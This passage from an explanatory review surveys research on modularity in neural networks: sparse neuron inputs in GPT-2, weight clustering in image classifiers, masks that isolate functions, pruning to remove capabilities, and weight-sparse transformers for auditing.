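where the variance is taken over many tokens, after rescaling. A component ranks highly if its write vector is well aligned with the neuron's read vector and its activation varies a lot. The researchers then kept only the highest-ranked components and replaced the others' activations with averages.

With 5% of the components, the resulting inputs still distinguished tokens that activated the neuron from tokens that didn't, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A random 25% of components scored only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. This shows that neurons depend on far fewer components than the dense weights suggest, but 5% can still be a large number. A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has about 43,000 possible inputs from earlier neurons and attention dimensions, so 5% is about 2,150.

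When Knittel and Pfister moderately restricted the inputs of all neurons at once, the models' predictions barely deteriorated. The one gated model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed more inputs than the GPT-2 models. With 15% to 25% of inputs kept, choosing them separately for each neuron no longer worked much better than keeping the components whose activations varied most. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, this happened at 5% to 10%.

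Sparse connections are not necessarily modular. In a ring where each neuron connects only to its nearest neighbours, every neuron has few connections, but the ring has no natural boundaries. Knittel and Pfister found that a neuron's most relevant inputs came disproportionately from the layers just before it, which resembles a chain more than a set of separate modules. They did not test whether the connections form clusters.

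### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in networks that classify images. They represented each network as a graph in which the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight, and divided the graph into 12 clusters. They then calculated

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ)

For each cluster Xᵢ, W is the total weight of the connections that leave it, and vol is the total weight of all connections at its neurons, counting those inside the cluster twice. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and reclustered the network. The table shows this share for five kinds of network. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and pruning here set 90% of the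 weights to zero.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, digits, with dropout and pruning | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Most of these networks are reliably more clustered than their shuffled versions, but none of the differences exceeds eight percentage points. ResNet-50 looks much more modular than the others, but so do its shuffled versions, so little of this difference comes from how training arranged the weights. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier report on this line of work, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In the fully connected networks with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a typical cluster's connection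 weight leads outside it, so the clusters are much less separate than the rooms in Simon's example.

Clusters may also form without a meaningful division of labour. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks that memorised the images were more clustered than their shuffled versions, with an average n-cut of 8.75 after pruning, compared with 9.15. Comparable networks trained on real digits showed a similar difference (8.88 and 9.18). When there were too many random images to memorise, the networks were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, even though the network may have learned only a list of arbitrary answers.

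Even so, the task makes some difference to clustering. When each image contained two different digits and the label was the last digit of their sum, a network could process the two halves separately, and its n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average. When both halves showed the same digit and the label was that digit, the difference was only 0.11. But mixing digits with images of vertical lines did not produce more clustering than either kind alone, although one would expect it to if separate regions handled the two kinds.

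Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters like these have functions. They removed each cluster's neurons one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but the typical cluster often wasn't unusually important. On a scale where 1 means as important as a random group, the averages ranged from 1.06 to 1.21 for VGG-16 and from 0.93 to 0.98 for ResNet-18, depending on how the researchers formed the clusters.

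In every network tested, the gap between the most and least affected categories of image was smaller, on average, after removing a cluster than after removing a random group of neurons. The gap should have been larger if each cluster served only a few categories. The clusters might still have functions that many categories share, such as detecting edges. Consistent with this, Hod and colleagues could usually generate an image that activated a whole cluster more strongly than a comparable image activated a random group. The effect was largest in a network where they had formed the clusters from neurons with correlated activations, so it partly follows from how the clusters were chosen. It was smaller, but still present, for many of the clusters based only on weights.

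### Separate functions, little reuse

Researchers who use clustering start from a network's structure and then look for functions, whereas Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started with a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They argue that neurons can be too coarse a unit, because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights.

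The researchers freeze a trained network and give each weight i a learned score lᵢ, which determines the probability that a mask keeps the weight. They then train the scores to minimise

loss on the chosen function + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term favours removing weights, and α sets how strongly. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half, without changing its value.

In one experiment, networks either added or multiplied two numbers and gave the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle. When a feed-forward network was left with only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. This is good evidence that the network separates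 the two functions, although the researchers caution that the separation may not be enough to prevent interference.

Another experiment tested whether a network would reuse weights. The network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Because the feed-forward network processed one pair at a time, it could have used the same weights for both. The table shows the network's accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing.

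| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because an ordinary network must use the same weights to transform information and to move it to the right place. They note that it is useful both to keep different functions in separate weights and to reuse the same weights for the same function. Separation lets an engineer change one function without disturbing another, and reuse lets training on one example improve every use of a function.

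If a network uses separate weights for a + b and c + d instead of reusing the same ones, an engineer who corrected the weights for a + b would leave the same error in c + d. Similar duplication might explain why some edits to facts in language models don't extend to closely related prompts, although that would need a separate test.

Csordás and colleagues also tested a transformer that had learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Its training data covered all kinds of command, including combinations with *jump*. They then trained a mask on data in which *jump* appeared only by itself, while other words also appeared in combinations. The masked model did much worse on combinations with *jump*, so the mask had removed weights that those combinations needed. They conclude that the model relied on specific patterns instead of reusable rules. However, the penalty on keeping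 weights could have favoured a shortcut for *jump* alone, even if the full model normally used a general rule.

In image classifiers, the method found weights that mattered almost exclusively for one category. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, a network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. This is compatible with the results for clusters, because a neuron used for many categories can have individual weights used for only one.

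### Pruning and removing a capability

If each skill had its own weights, it would be easy to extract one skill from a general model or delete an unwanted one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this on small networks that judged whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd. Each network learned six basic tasks and two combined tasks. Task A combined three of the basic tasks and task B combined the other three, so A and B shared no positions.

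The researchers removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least for A, then retrained the network on A for 1,000 steps. That is too few to learn A from scratch, so any recovery meant that some of the original mechanism had survived. After removing as many neurons as they could while still recovering A, they could often partly recover B too. The result depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning eliminated B. Tasks with nothing in common can therefore share neurons, but they don't always.

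A drop in a test score after ablation is weak evidence that a capability has gone, because brief retraining may restore it. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability needs to test whether retraining brings it back, and whether the ablation damaged other abilities.

Michaud and colleagues could produce a cleaner separation by continuing to train on A with the penalty

R = Σₙ √(Σᵢ θₙᵢ²)

where θₙᵢ is the i-th weight of neuron n. The square root makes it worthwhile to reduce all of a neuron's weights to zero together, instead of making every neuron slightly smaller. After this training, they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

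Researchers also pruned neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code. After a moderate amount of retraining, removing random neurons worked as well as removing those with the lowest estimated importance for Python. This counts against a clear division between "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. But the importance scores were approximate, and retraining may have moved functions to other neurons. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning removed other skills.

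With the same amount of data, pruning produced better small Python models than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. Pruning can therefore be useful even if a model has no natural modules. The importance scores that Zhou and colleagues used on MoE models may identify the neurons that a model currently relies on, but other neurons might be able to learn to do the same work.

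### Auditing part by part

Auditing depends on the first two criteria. Filan and colleagues describe the attraction of modularity as being able to inspect each module separately and then combine the results to understand the whole system. This works only if the auditor can describe what each module does and account for everything that passes between modules, so understanding a few neurons in an otherwise tangled network is not enough.

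Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. To make the models easier to inspect, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Replacing all activations outside a circuit with their averages preserved performance on the task, while replacing those inside the circuit severely reduced performance.

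One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and the sign of another depends on whether the mark is single or double. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The complete circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit determines whether to close one or two levels of brackets. It measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, even in the complete model, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Understanding one part of the model revealed a failure in its behaviour, which is the kind of result an auditor would want.

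But small circuits are not necessarily isolated. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. On harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things.

Making the weights sparser also reduced the models' ability to predict code, but enlarging the models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

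Auditors usually have to examine an existing dense model. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.
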